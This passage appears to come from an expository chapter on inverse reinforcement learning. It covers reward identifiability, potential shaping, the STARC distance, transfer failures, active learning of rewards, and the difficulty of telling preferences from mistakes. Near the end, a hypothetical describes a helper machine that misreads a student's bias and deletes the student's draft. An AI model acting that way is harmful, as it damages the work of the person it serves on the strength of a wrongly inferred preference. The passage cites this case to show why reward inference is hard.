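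Some of those link parameters correct mistakes in the map rather than reflect what drivers like. In Nottingham, the map listed a road as private property because of a gate that is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, and the algorithm gave it a large positive correction. In Spokane, the algorithm gave a large negative correction to a stretch that the map wrongly showed as drivable. These corrections produce better routes, but they are useless on roads that were not in the training data. When Barnes and colleagues tried each region's reward in other regions, accuracy fell, which they took as a sign of local tastes. Local peculiarities of the data could have the same effect.

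### Reward models for language models

Developers of language models learn rewards from comparisons instead of journeys. They show people two answers to the same question, record which one each person prefers, and train a neural network, the reward model, to give each answer a number. The usual assumption is that a person prefers answer $A$ to answer $B$ with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\exp(r(A))}{\exp(r(A)) + \exp(r(B))}.$$

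This is the Boltzmann formula for a choice between two options, which is also the logit model that Rawat and Rust trace from McFadden's work in economics to modern IRL. If 73 people out of 100 prefer $A$, the best estimate of the difference in reward is about 1, as it was for the commuter's routes. The gradient is again what people chose minus what the model predicted they would choose. In *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues treat demonstrations and human feedback as two sources of data for one problem, and return to linear programming to solve it.

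Fitting a reward model takes much less computation than IRL from journeys. A person who compares two finished answers is not planning ahead, so the fitting does not require solving an MDP at each step. The developers then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

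## How many reward functions fit the same behaviour?

When people compare two answers to the same question, their choices reveal only the difference in reward between them. If a developer adds 5 to the reward of every answer to that question, the reward model predicts the same choices as before. Rewards inferred from journeys have this ambiguity and some larger ones. Even an observer who knew the demonstrator's policy in every state would find infinitely many reward functions that produce it. Identifiability is the extent to which perfect knowledge of the behaviour would determine the reward function, so it limits what can be inferred from any amount of data.

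How much the limit matters depends on how the reward functions that fit the behaviour differ. Some differ only in scale, like a price in pounds and the same price in pence. Others have the same best policy in the place where the observer watched the demonstrator, but opposite best policies once the roads, the timetable or the planner's patience changes.

### The all-zero reward and changes of scale

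If every reward is zero, every policy earns the same total, so every policy is optimal. An observer who assumes the demonstrator is optimal can therefore explain any behaviour with the all-zero reward. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) mentions another solution, which rewards only the action the demonstrator takes in each state. If each of those actions earns 1 and all others earn 0, the demonstrator collects the maximum reward at every step. This solution is just as uninformative, because it explains any behaviour by assuming that the demonstrator likes it.

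Further observation never rules out the all-zero reward for an optimal demonstrator. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add that no algorithm can be guaranteed to recognise an agent without preferences. Such an agent may behave exactly like one with strong preferences, so an algorithm that always recognised the agent without preferences would sometimes mistake the other for it. The other two behavioural models usually exclude the all-zero reward. Under that reward, a Boltzmann-rational or maximum causal entropy demonstrator would choose evenly between the actions, unlike the commuter, who took the scenic route on 73 mornings out of 100.

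Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also leaves the best policy unchanged. So does adding a constant $c$ to every reward, since this raises every policy's total by $c/(1-\gamma)$. Amin and Singh treat both as changes of units. They standardise rewards by subtracting the smallest and dividing by the range, so rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states become 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Under the Boltzmann model the scale does affect behaviour, because larger differences in reward make choices more consistent. But an observer can infer the scale from behaviour only if they know the rationality parameter $\beta$. The commuter's preference for the scenic route came out as 1 assuming $\beta = 1$, but would have been 0.5 with $\beta = 2$.

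### Potential shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell described a less obvious change in 1999. Give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential. Potential shaping adds to the reward the discounted potential of the next state and subtracts the potential of the present one:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Along any trajectory, all the added terms cancel except $-\Phi(s_0)$. For example, the first step adds $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$, and the second step, after discounting, subtracts it. The remaining term depends only on the starting state, so shaping changes the total discounted reward of every policy from that state by the same amount. Adding a constant to every reward is the special case in which all states have the same potential.

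Suppose there are two states, A and B, and at each step the agent can stay where it is or move to the other. The true reward is 1 for each step the agent stays in A and 0 otherwise, and the discount factor is 0.9. Giving B a potential of 10 and A a potential of 0 produces a second reward function.

| Transition | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to A | 1 | 1 |
| A to B | 0 | 9 |
| B to B | 0 | −1 |
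| B to A | 0 | −10 |

The two columns lead to the same behaviour, even though they look like the preferences of very different agents. Starting from A, an agent that stays for good collects $1/(1-0.9) = 10$ under either reward. An agent that leaves, comes straight back and then stays collects $0.81 \times 10 = 8.1$ under the true reward. Under the shaped reward it collects $9 - 0.9 \times 10 + 8.1$, which is also 8.1. Every other plan that starts in A also has the same total under both rewards. For plans that start in B, the shaped totals are all 10 lower, so the ranking is the same there too.

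Under the shaped reward, the agent receives 9 for moving from A to B, loses 1 for each step it stays in B, and loses 10 for returning to A. With a discount factor of 0.9, a loss of 10 one step later is worth 9 now, so the agent gains nothing by going to B and straight back. Staying longer doesn't help, because the loss of 1 per step cancels the benefit of delaying the loss of 10.

A less patient agent does gain, because with a discount factor of 0.5 the repayment is worth only 5 now. Under the shaped reward, an agent in A that moves to B and stays there collects $9 - 0.5 \times 2 = 8$, compared with 2 for staying in A for good. Under the true reward it should still stay in A, which earns 2 in total, compared with 0.5 for leaving and returning. If someone learned the shaped reward from a patient demonstrator and gave it to an impatient planner, the planner would leave A at the first opportunity.

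### Redistribution over next states

A different ambiguity arises when the result of an action depends on chance. Suppose the commuter can cycle to work for a reward of 6, or take a bus that is late half the time. One reward function gives 10 for arriving by bus on time and 0 for arriving late. Another gives 5 either way, and a third gives 0 for arriving on time and 10 for arriving late. The bus has an expected reward of 5 in each case, so the commuter cycles equally often under all three. An observer therefore cannot tell from these choices, however many mornings they watch, whether the commuter dislikes being late, enjoys it or is indifferent.

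Skalse and Abate call this change "redistribution". It can move reward between the possible next states in any way that keeps the expected reward of each action the same. It can also set the reward for a next state that never occurs to any number. If the bus never breaks down, we can't infer from the data how much the commuter would mind a breakdown.

As with the loan, the reward functions lead to different choices when circumstances change. If buses start arriving on time on 90 percent of mornings, the bus is worth 9 under the first reward function, 5 under the second and 1 under the third. The commuter should switch to the bus only under the first.

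An algorithm that assigns rewards to actions and ignores their results has the same problem. It learns that taking the bus is worth 5, which is correct for all three possibilities while half the buses are late. It still assigns 5 after the service improves, even if the bus is now worth 9 to the commuter.

### What each behavioural model determines

Skalse and Abate prove that, under the Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy models with known $\beta$ or $\alpha$, two reward functions lead to the same policy if and only if potential shaping and redistribution can turn one into the other. Shaping doesn't change the Boltzmann policy because it lowers the value $Q^*(s,a)$ of every action in a state by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, and the choice probabilities depend only on differences between those values.

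For maximum causal entropy, Cao and colleagues give a formula for every reward function on states and actions that fits a policy $\pi$. Choose any number $v(s)$ for each state, and set

$$R(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s').$$

The resulting reward function produces exactly the policy $\pi$, and $v$ is the value of each state under that reward. If $v$ is zero everywhere, the reward is the logarithm of the choice probability, multiplied by $\alpha$. An agent with that reward has no reason to look ahead, because all states are equally good. The same behaviour therefore fits both a far-sighted agent and a short-sighted one with different tastes.

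Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward function has $nk$ numbers, but the policy has only $n(k-1)$ independent ones, since the probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves $n$ free numbers, one for each state. On the map with 1,000 road segments and three turns at each, 1,000 of the 3,000 rewards would remain undetermined even if we knew a driver's policy perfectly.

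This ambiguity is harmless for some purposes. Skalse and Abate also prove that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, in a given environment with a given discount factor, exactly when they differ only by shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. A reward learned from a Boltzmann-rational or maximum causal entropy demonstrator can differ from the true one only in these ways. It therefore ranks all policies in that environment correctly, and a machine that maximises it there will choose a policy that is best under the true reward. The result assumes unlimited data and a demonstrator who acts as the model describes. If the observer also has to work out how the demonstrator makes mistakes, many more reward functions fit.

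An optimal demonstrator reveals less. Here an observer can choose any new value $\psi(s)$ for every state, and then any rewards that satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[R'(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\psi(s')\right] \le \psi(s),$$

with equality for the optimal actions and only for those. The optimal actions have to reach the new value exactly, while the others can fall short of it by any amount. If a perfectly consistent commuter always takes the scenic route, the rewards for the scenic route, the motorway and the train could be 10, 9 and 0, or just as well 10, 0 and 9. The observer knows the best option but not the order of the rest. Except in the tiny case of one state and two actions, Skalse and Abate show that optimal behaviour does not in general fix the ranking of policies. Even the set of best policies is in doubt if the demonstrator always breaks ties in the same way, because an action that is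 just as good may then never appear in the data.

Slips and variety in behaviour are therefore useful evidence. If the model is right, a commuter who occasionally takes the train and hardly ever takes the motorway shows that the train is their second choice.

### The STARC distance

Measuring how bad an ambiguity is requires a measure of how different two reward functions are. Subtracting their values does not work, because the size of the difference does not show whether the functions rank policies the same way. Multiplying a reward function by 1,000 changes its values greatly but leaves its ranking of all policies the same. If a reward function's values are tiny, it differs only slightly from its negative, even though the negative ranks all policies in the opposite order.

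Skalse and Abate use the STARC (standardised reward comparison) distance, which removes irrelevant differences between reward functions before comparing them. Their standard version has three steps.

1. Among all the reward functions that differ from the given one by shaping and redistribution, find the one with the smallest length (the square root of the sum of its squared values). Call it $c(R)$.
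2. Divide $c(R)$ by its length, so that scale no longer matters. If the length is zero, leave it alone.
3. Do the same for the other reward function, and take half the straight-line distance between the two results.

As a formula, for reward functions that are not reduced to zero in the first step,

$$d(R_1,R_2) = \frac{1}{2}\left\lVert \frac{c(R_1)}{\lVert c(R_1)\rVert} - \frac{c(R_2)}{\lVert c(R_2)\rVert} \right\rVert.$$

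After the second step, both reward functions are points on a sphere of radius 1. If $\theta$ is the angle between them, measured at the centre, the distance is $\sin(\theta/2)$. This distance is 0 when the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 when they rank them in exactly opposite orders.

In the two-state example, the distance between the true reward and the shaped one is 0 when the discount factor is 0.9, because the first step gives the same result for both. When the discount factor is 0.5, the first step gives different results.

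| Transition | True reward after step 1 | Shaped reward after step 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0.7 | −1.7 |
| A to B | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| B to B | −0.2 | 2.2 |
| B to A | −0.1 | −0.9 |

The true reward now clearly favours staying in A, and the shaped one favours staying in B. Their lengths are 0.84 and 2.95, the angle between them is about 134 degrees, and the STARC distance is 0.92. The same two reward functions are equivalent for one planner and nearly opposite for another. The STARC distance is always defined for a particular environment and discount factor.

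The distance also limits how much harm a wrong reward can do. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected total of a policy under the true reward $R_1$. Suppose a machine switches from policy $\pi_1$ to policy $\pi_2$ because a learned reward $R_2$ ranks $\pi_2$ at least as high. Then the loss under the true reward satisfies

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U\left(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\right) d(R_1,R_2),$$

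where $U$ is a constant that does not depend on the two reward functions. A small distance means that no such switch can lose much of the range between the best and the worst policy. There is a matching lower bound: for any two reward functions, some switch loses at least a fixed multiple of the distance, again as a share of that range. Skalse and Abate show that any other measure with both properties must agree with theirs up to constant factors. These are bounds on the worst case, and a particular machine may never make the switch that does the damage.

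### Why a learned reward may not transfer

Skalse and Abate used this measure to show how badly transfer can go wrong. Suppose an observer learns a reward in one environment and uses it in another where the transition probabilities differ in even one state. Whatever the demonstrator did, the reward functions that fit the behaviour include pairs whose STARC distance in the new environment is as close to 1 as one likes. The same is true if only the discount factor changes, provided that actions have some effect on where the agent goes next. Both results hold for all three behavioural models and for any other model whose predictions are unaffected by redistribution or shaping.

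They illustrate the first result with a slippery grid. An agent that tries to go right moves straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability one third, and the other directions work the same way. One reward function gives 1 for every move that ends further right, −1 for every move that ends further left, and 0 for straight up or down. Another gives 2 for diagonal moves to the right but −1 for the straight one, −2 for diagonal moves to the left but 1 for the straight one, and 0 for straight up or down. On the slippery grid, both average 1 for trying to go right, −1 for trying to go left and 0 for trying to go up or down, so no behaviour there can distinguish them. If the grid stops being slippery and every move goes straight, an agent with the first reward function goes right and an agent with the second goes left.

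For any given pair of reward functions, a small enough change in the environment does only a small amount of damage. But infinitely many reward functions fit the behaviour, and however small the change, some of them are extreme enough to turn it into a large difference. In the two-state example, potentials of 1,000 and −1,000 on B both leave behaviour unchanged at a discount factor of 0.9. At 0.89 the shaping terms no longer fully cancel, which leaves a reward of $0.01 \times 1{,}000 = 10$ for every arrival in B under the first potential, including steps spent staying there, and −10 under the second. Staying in A earns only 1, so the first agent goes straight to B, while the second avoids it. The STARC distance between the two reward functions at 0.89 is 0.998.

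Few people would take those reward functions seriously. A reward of 1,000 for catching the bus on time and −990 for being late also fits the commuter's old data, with the usual average of 5, but it is implausible. A prior that favours small or simple rewards makes such cases improbable, as Skalse and Abate discuss in an appendix. If the true reward is probably simple and the algorithm looks for simple rewards, the learned reward will probably be close to the true one, as long as the simple reward functions that fit are close to one another. That condition has to be checked for each application. Confidence in the learned reward then comes from the prior rather than the behaviour, and the algorithm would misread a commuter with unusual tastes.

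Transfer can succeed, but the theorems show that nobody can guarantee it from behaviour alone. The simulated ant, for example, learned to crawl well on two legs using a reward from a different body. Restricting the form of the reward can help in the same way as a prior. If the designer allows only one feature, staying in A, then no weight on that feature can have the same effect as a loan, and the ambiguity disappears. But the designer has removed it by ruling out the alternatives in advance, and the true reward may have been among them.

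### Two discount factors or two environments

Shaping does not cancel when the discount factor changes, so observing behaviour under two discount factors may help identify the reward. Cao and colleagues prove that if two maximum causal entropy demonstrators have the same reward function on states and actions but different discount factors, or act in sufficiently different environments, their policies together determine the reward up to an added constant.

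The two-state example is small enough to check by hand. Suppose an observer has seen one agent with a discount factor of 0.9 and another with 0.5. Any reward that fits both must differ from the true one by shaping at 0.9, with some potentials $w$, and also by shaping at 0.5, with some potentials $u$. The two adjustments have to be equal for every transition:

$$0.9\,w(s') - w(s) = 0.5\,u(s') - u(s).$$

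For staying in A, this gives $u(A) = 0.2\,w(A)$, and for staying in B, it gives $u(B) = 0.2\,w(B)$. Substituting these into the equation for moving from A to B leaves $0.8\,w(B) = 0.8\,w(A)$. The potentials must therefore be equal, so the rewards can change only by adding the same constant to all of them. The loan from the earlier example fails this test because the less patient agent would have taken it.

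The environments have to differ in ways that the agent can exploit through its choices. Suppose a commuter alternates between home and work at each step, whatever they do. Adding 5 to every reward at home changes none of their choices under any discount factor, because they cannot be at home more often. Comparing patient and impatient commuters therefore would not reveal how much they like being at home.

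Small differences between the discount factors also require very accurate data. Cao and colleagues note that the method's reliability depends on how well-conditioned the equations are, that is, how much they magnify errors. In the two-state example with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, an error of 0.1 in the equation for moving from A to B causes an error of about 0.125 in the difference between the potentials. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the resulting error is 1.1, larger than the reward for staying in A.

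For people, the hardest condition to meet is that the two agents share a reward function. A patient driver and an impatient one may well choose different roads, but they probably like different things as well, and we can't directly observe a person's discount factor. The data provide a partial check on whether the agents share a reward. Two agents in the two-state example supply four independent choice probabilities, while the reward has only three unknown differences, so if the agents want different things, usually no single reward will fit both. With a limited number of noisy observations, though, it can be hard to tell a real conflict from chance.

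An observer can avoid comparing different people by watching the same person in two environments, but must know the transition probabilities in both and assume that the person's reward did not change in between. Cao and colleagues also assume that the reward depends only on the state and the action. The bus breaks that assumption, because taking it is worth 5 when it is often late and 9 when it is punctual. The observer would have to assign the reward to arriving on time instead, which requires knowing beforehand that punctuality is what matters.

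*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns the requirement into a test on the rank of a matrix that an observer can compute from the transition probabilities and discount factors. It also gives conditions under which data from several experts are enough to train an optimal agent in a particular new environment, even when the reward remains ambiguous. Both results require the experts to share one reward function.

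A known deadline can take the place of a second environment. If nothing is at stake after the end, a person's last choice depends only on immediate rewards. Their choice one step earlier also reflects what they expect from the final step, so the difference between the two choices shows how they value the next states. Kim, Garg and colleagues used this idea in 2021 for deterministic environments, and Cao and colleagues extended it to environments with randomness. Their conditions include that every state can be reached in time, that the reward at the end is known, and that the reward function stays the same at every step. If the reward function can change from step to step, all of the ambiguity returns. A tenant in the last month of a lease comes close to having such a deadline, but most of what people do has no end date that both they and the observer know.

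### Choosing where to watch

An observer who controls the environment can design one that helps narrow down the reward. Amin and Singh studied a setting in which an experimenter chooses how actions lead from one state to another and observes an optimal agent whose reward depends only on the state. They mention a psychologist rearranging a mouse's maze and a driver asked to cross several kinds of terrain. Each experiment adds linear inequalities that the reward must satisfy, like those in Ng and Russell's program, and the experimenter keeps only the rewards that satisfy all of them.

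A simple gamble shows how much an experimenter can learn by controlling which choices the agent faces. Suppose the experimenter knows the agent's best and worst states, and sets their rewards at 1 and 0. The agent can choose between staying permanently in some other state and taking a gamble that puts it permanently in the best state with probability one half, and in the worst state otherwise. If the agent refuses the gamble, the other state's reward is at least 0.5, so the next gamble can offer the best state with probability three quarters, and so on. Each choice halves the range in which the reward could lie, so ten choices narrow it to 1/1,024 of its original width.

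Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can set the transitions freely can recover the reward up to scale and an added constant, which is as much as theory allows. The number of experiments needed grows only logarithmically. When the experimenter must choose from a fixed list of environments, always picking the most informative one next makes near-optimal use of a limited number of experiments. The method gives no answer for an agent whose reward is the same everywhere.

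*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies a more natural setting. A machine carries out a series of tasks for a person, who demonstrates the right behaviour whenever the machine does something they would not have done. The aim is to keep the number of these mistakes low. The demonstrations come from ordinary use instead of from an experimenter's tests, but the person must notice every mistake, be able to show the machine what to do instead, and want the same thing in every task.

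Experts' time is expensive, so recent work has concentrated on using as little of it as possible. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) considers a learner with a fixed set of environments that differ only in their starting distributions and transition probabilities. In each round, the learner picks an environment and an expert demonstrates the task there. A robotics laboratory can easily create such environments by changing the weight or friction of the objects, but each demonstration takes a skilled operator's time.

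Their algorithm first cycles through the environments until it has a rough estimate of the reward. It then estimates how much information each environment would add, using the curvature of the optimal value, which measures how strongly the best policy responds to a change in each part of the reward. No number of demonstrations in an environment will help identify parts of the reward where this curvature is zero, as it is for potential shaping and for states the expert cannot reach. The algorithm selects the environment that would add the most information about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain, and the expert gives the next demonstration there.

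Villin and colleagues prove that the worst shortfall across the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$ after $n$ rounds, at a rate that does not depend on the number of environments. In an environment outside the set, some error may remain no matter how many rounds the learner runs. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn a reward that transferred equally well. The theory requires a cautious first phase, with a threshold that grows with the fourth power of the task's length, but a much shorter phase worked in practice.

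The guarantee assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert follows the maximum causal entropy model with a known weight on randomness. Villin and colleagues extend it to imperfect experts, with an extra error proportional to how far the expert falls short. Someone watching commuters doesn't have the list of features and can't choose the environment, for example by making trains less reliable to learn how much commuters mind being late. Everyday changes such as roadworks or a new timetable provide some variation, but the observer can't control when they happen, and they may leave the important questions untested.

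In *Reward Compatibility*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) stopped searching for a single answer and instead scored each candidate reward by how far the demonstrator falls short of the best possible total under it. In the two-state example, a demonstrator who stays in A has a shortfall of 0 under the true reward. Under a reward of −1 for each step spent staying in A, the shortfall is 10, since leaving A for good would have earned 0 instead of −10. Older theory sorted rewards into those that fit and those that did not. A graded score lets algorithms handle much larger problems and demonstrators who are not quite optimal. It does not narrow the choice, because the loan and the all-zero reward also have a shortfall of 0. Using the score requires a candidate reward to test, and choosing between candidates that score equally well requires other evidence, such as the demonstrator's answers to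 questions.

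## Can preferences be told apart from mistakes?

So far, the observer has known how the demonstrator's preferences lead to actions, except perhaps for a parameter such as $\beta$. With real people, the observer has to infer this too. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. An observer who assumes the smoker is rational apart from random slips may predict their behaviour well, but will infer that they value smoking, when they may actually value quitting and be bad at it.

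### Planners and rewards

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person as a pair made up of a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the person's biases and limitations. A pair fits the observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. They assume that the observer knows the policy and the environment perfectly, so more observation would add nothing.

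Their first theorem is that any reward function fits any policy $\pi$, given a suitable planner. This is true because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always produces $\pi$. Here are three pairs of planner and reward function that fit any policy, with the smoker as an example.

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the smoker |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | They want every cigarette they smoke |
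| Perverse: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | They hate every cigarette and always choose what they hate |
| Indifferent: produces this policy for any reward function | 0 for everything | They want nothing and smoke automatically |

The greedy planner is perfectly rational under its reward function, which Cao and colleagues also mention. Watching the person in more environments doesn't help, because all three pairs can be extended to fit whatever the person does there. More environments did help in Amin and Singh's experiments with optimal agents.

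A machine that has to act without knowing the reward can't choose a policy that guarantees a small shortfall either. Let $J_R(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of the machine's policy $\pi$ under some reward function $R$. If $R$ is right, the machine falls short of the best possible total by $\max J_R - J_R(\pi)$. If $-R$ is right, it falls short by $J_R(\pi) - \min J_R$. The two shortfalls add up to the whole range between the best and the worst policy, so one of them is at least half of that range. Since both reward functions fit the person's behaviour, the machine can't rule out the larger shortfall.

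### Why simplicity does not settle it

The three pairs seem contrived, and scientists normally reject contrived explanations by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of it. They prove that all three pairs are almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits the behaviour.

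1. Take the shortest program that produces any pair $(p, R)$ that fits the policy. Call its length $K_{\min}$.
2. Add an instruction to apply $p$ to $R$. The program now produces the policy $\pi$.
3. Add an instruction to build a planner that always returns $\pi$, and pair it with a reward of zero.

The result is a program for the indifferent pair, so

$$K(p_\pi, 0) \le K_{\min} + c,$$

where $p_\pi$ is the indifferent planner and $c$ is the length of the added instructions. In any reasonable programming language these are short, however complicated the person is. The proofs for the other two pairs differ only in step 3.

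This theorem alone doesn't rule out that the true pair is also the simplest, in which case a simplicity prior could still strongly favour it. The usual simplicity prior halves the probability for each extra bit of program, so a gap of ten bits means odds of about 1,000 to 1. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore add a conjecture that any pair we would find reasonable is much more complex than the simplest. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable pair must specify how strong this effect is for each product and each person. The policy contains the prices people would pay, but not how much of each price was a mistake. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. In 1974, Slovic and Tversky found that people gave different answers about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle involving gambles,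 and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. All this is good evidence for the conjecture, but it can't be proved because nobody has a formal definition of "reasonable".

Another of their results doesn't need the conjecture. For any planner $p$, define $-p$ as the planner that treats each reward function as $p$ would treat its negative. Then $(-p)(-R) = p(R)$, so if the true pair $(p, R)$ fits the behaviour, so does $(-p, -R)$, which has the opposite reward. The programs for the two pairs differ by little more than a couple of minus signs, so simplicity provides almost no reason to prefer either.

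Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the indifferent pair, because that pair takes about as long to run as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs in the table, but a combination that uses the indifferent pair in some states and the greedy pair in the rest could still meet the requirement.

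### Doing better than the demonstrator

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a related objection in a 2015 essay, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. In his "easy" version, the observer has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do in every situation, and needs only a reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano considered even this problem wide open.

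An algorithm that assumes a person is optimal can infer only reward functions under which the person's own policy is the best possible. A machine that maximises one of these in the same environment can at best match the person. That may be enough for a machine meant to drive like an expert, but Christiano was concerned with machines that would have to make better decisions than people, for example in designing a city or running a company.

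To improve on the person, the machine needs a model of their mistakes to determine which parts of their behaviour to drop. As Christiano put it, "The error model isn't an afterthought". The Boltzmann model, for example, treats less common choices as slips. A machine that used it to learn from the commuter who took the scenic route on 73 mornings out of 100 would take that route every day. But in the version where the commuter was late on 20 mornings, 17 of the 27 fast trips were on late mornings and were probably the right choice. If the machine had no information about lateness, it would treat those trips as mistakes too and take the scenic route instead.

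Developers usually prefer the model that predicts behaviour most accurately, but that doesn't solve this problem, because even a perfect prediction would include a person's mistakes without marking them as mistakes. Rohin Shah, who republished Christiano's essay in a series on value learning, concluded that finding out how people are biased seems very hard even with infinite data. Christiano accepted that simple error models work in narrow domains where people are close to rational, such as driving from one place to another.

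### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann call their result "no reason for despair". People constantly judge each other's preferences and weaknesses, and they often agree. Since observed behaviour and a preference for simple explanations aren't enough to justify these judgements, people must share further beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call these beliefs normative assumptions.

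Their theorems allow every conceivable planner, including ones that nobody would attribute to a person, so they show that an observer needs normative assumptions, not that inference is hopeless. Nobody thinks the smoker is perfectly perverse, even though the perverse pair predicts the smoking perfectly. Even the modest assumption that people usually succeed at simple things they are trying to do excludes that pair. But if a normative assumption is wrong, an observer may never discover the error from behaviour alone.

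Asking the smoker also requires the observer to assume that people are usually honest and right about what they want. The answer "I want to quit" is behaviour too, so the complete policy includes it and the indifferent planner reproduces it. The assumption is plausible for many questions, though Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of questions can change how people assess their own values.

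Another source of evidence is the process that leads to a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. Her hand loses only if he holds two particular cards, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls, matching his bet so that they compare hands. She may want the money and have judged her chances from the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that he will. The two rewards are exact opposites, but the steps of her reasoning would show which is right. For a human Alice, though, someone would first have to work out which processes in her brain represent the cards, Bob's manner and the chance of winning.

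### Building in known biases

Evans and colleagues used Bayesian inference to choose among a short list of plausible planners. Their simulated people can have false beliefs, such as thinking that a closed restaurant is open. They can also discount the future hyperbolically, so that a reward $d$ steps away counts for $1/(1+kd)$ of its value, where $k$ sets how impatient they are. The algorithm infers the person's beliefs, impatience, randomness and preferences together.

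Suppose someone sets out for a vegetarian café five steps away and passes a doughnut shop after three. The doughnut is worth 6, the café meal is worth $v$, and $k = 1$. At the start, the doughnut counts for $6/4 = 1.5$ and the meal for $v/6$, so the person heads for the café if $v$ is above 9. At the shop door, the doughnut counts for 6 and the meal for $v/3$, so they buy the doughnut if $v$ is below 18. If they set out for the café and end up with a doughnut, the meal must be worth between 9 and 18 to them, which is more than the doughnut. An ordinary discount factor can't explain this change of mind, because it keeps the relative value of the two options the same as the person approaches. The standard model can explain the behaviour only as a random slip or as an inefficient route to a doughnut.

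Evans and colleagues call a person Naive if they don't foresee the temptation, and Sophisticated if they foresee it and take a longer route to avoid the doughnut shop. In one test, a person chose doughnuts on two trips and took the longer route to the café on a third. From these trips, the algorithm calculated a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café, whereas a model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts.

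There was no true preference to compare this with, so the researchers showed the same trips to 50 people, and 54 percent thought the person preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so opinion may have been evenly split. Support was clearer in an experiment where 120 people first saw the person choose the café on two earlier trips, then rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation of the new routes. Agreement with human judges shows that the algorithm's normative assumptions match theirs, but the assumptions could still be wrong. The algorithm treats the undiscounted values as what the person really wants, but someone who sees nothing wrong with impatience could conclude that the person really wants the doughnut.

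A list of biases written by hand will also be incomplete. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) points to a more systematic approach, resource-rational analysis, which models people as making the best decisions they can with limited resources. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss the related idea that many biases may have been efficient in the environments where people evolved. They object that working this out seems extremely difficult in practice, and that it assumes people's goals roughly match evolution's.

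### Learning the biases from data

An algorithm that assumes the wrong bias can infer the wrong reward. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but an algorithm that attributes the missed deadline to impatience might infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night. A machine trying to help might then delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

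Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner itself, using a neural network whose structure resembles a standard planning algorithm. If the rewards are known, gradient descent can adjust the network until it reproduces the demonstrator's policies. Once the network is trained, gradient descent can adjust an unknown reward until the network produces the observed policy.

"On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference" (Shah et al., 2019) assumes that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This is not enough to tell preferences from mistakes, because a planner that minimises reward would behave identically in every task if the rewards were negated. One version of the method therefore uses some tasks with known rewards. The other assumes that the person is close to optimal, and first trains the neural network that models their planning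 to imitate simulated optimal agents.

The experiments used 8,000 demonstrations in random grids of 14 by 14 squares, each with rewards on seven squares. For the version with known rewards, 7,000 of the demonstrations came with their reward functions. There were six simulated demonstrators, one optimal and five with biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, plus a noisy version of each. Each figure below is the reward a machine would earn by planning perfectly with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum.

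| Method | Six demonstrators without noise | Six with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assuming optimality | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Network, assuming Boltzmann rationality | 75 | 85 | 80 |
| Network, biases learned with some known rewards | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Network, biases learned from a near-optimal start | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Network, biases learned from a random start | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Exact planner, assuming near-optimality | 96 | 48 | 72 |

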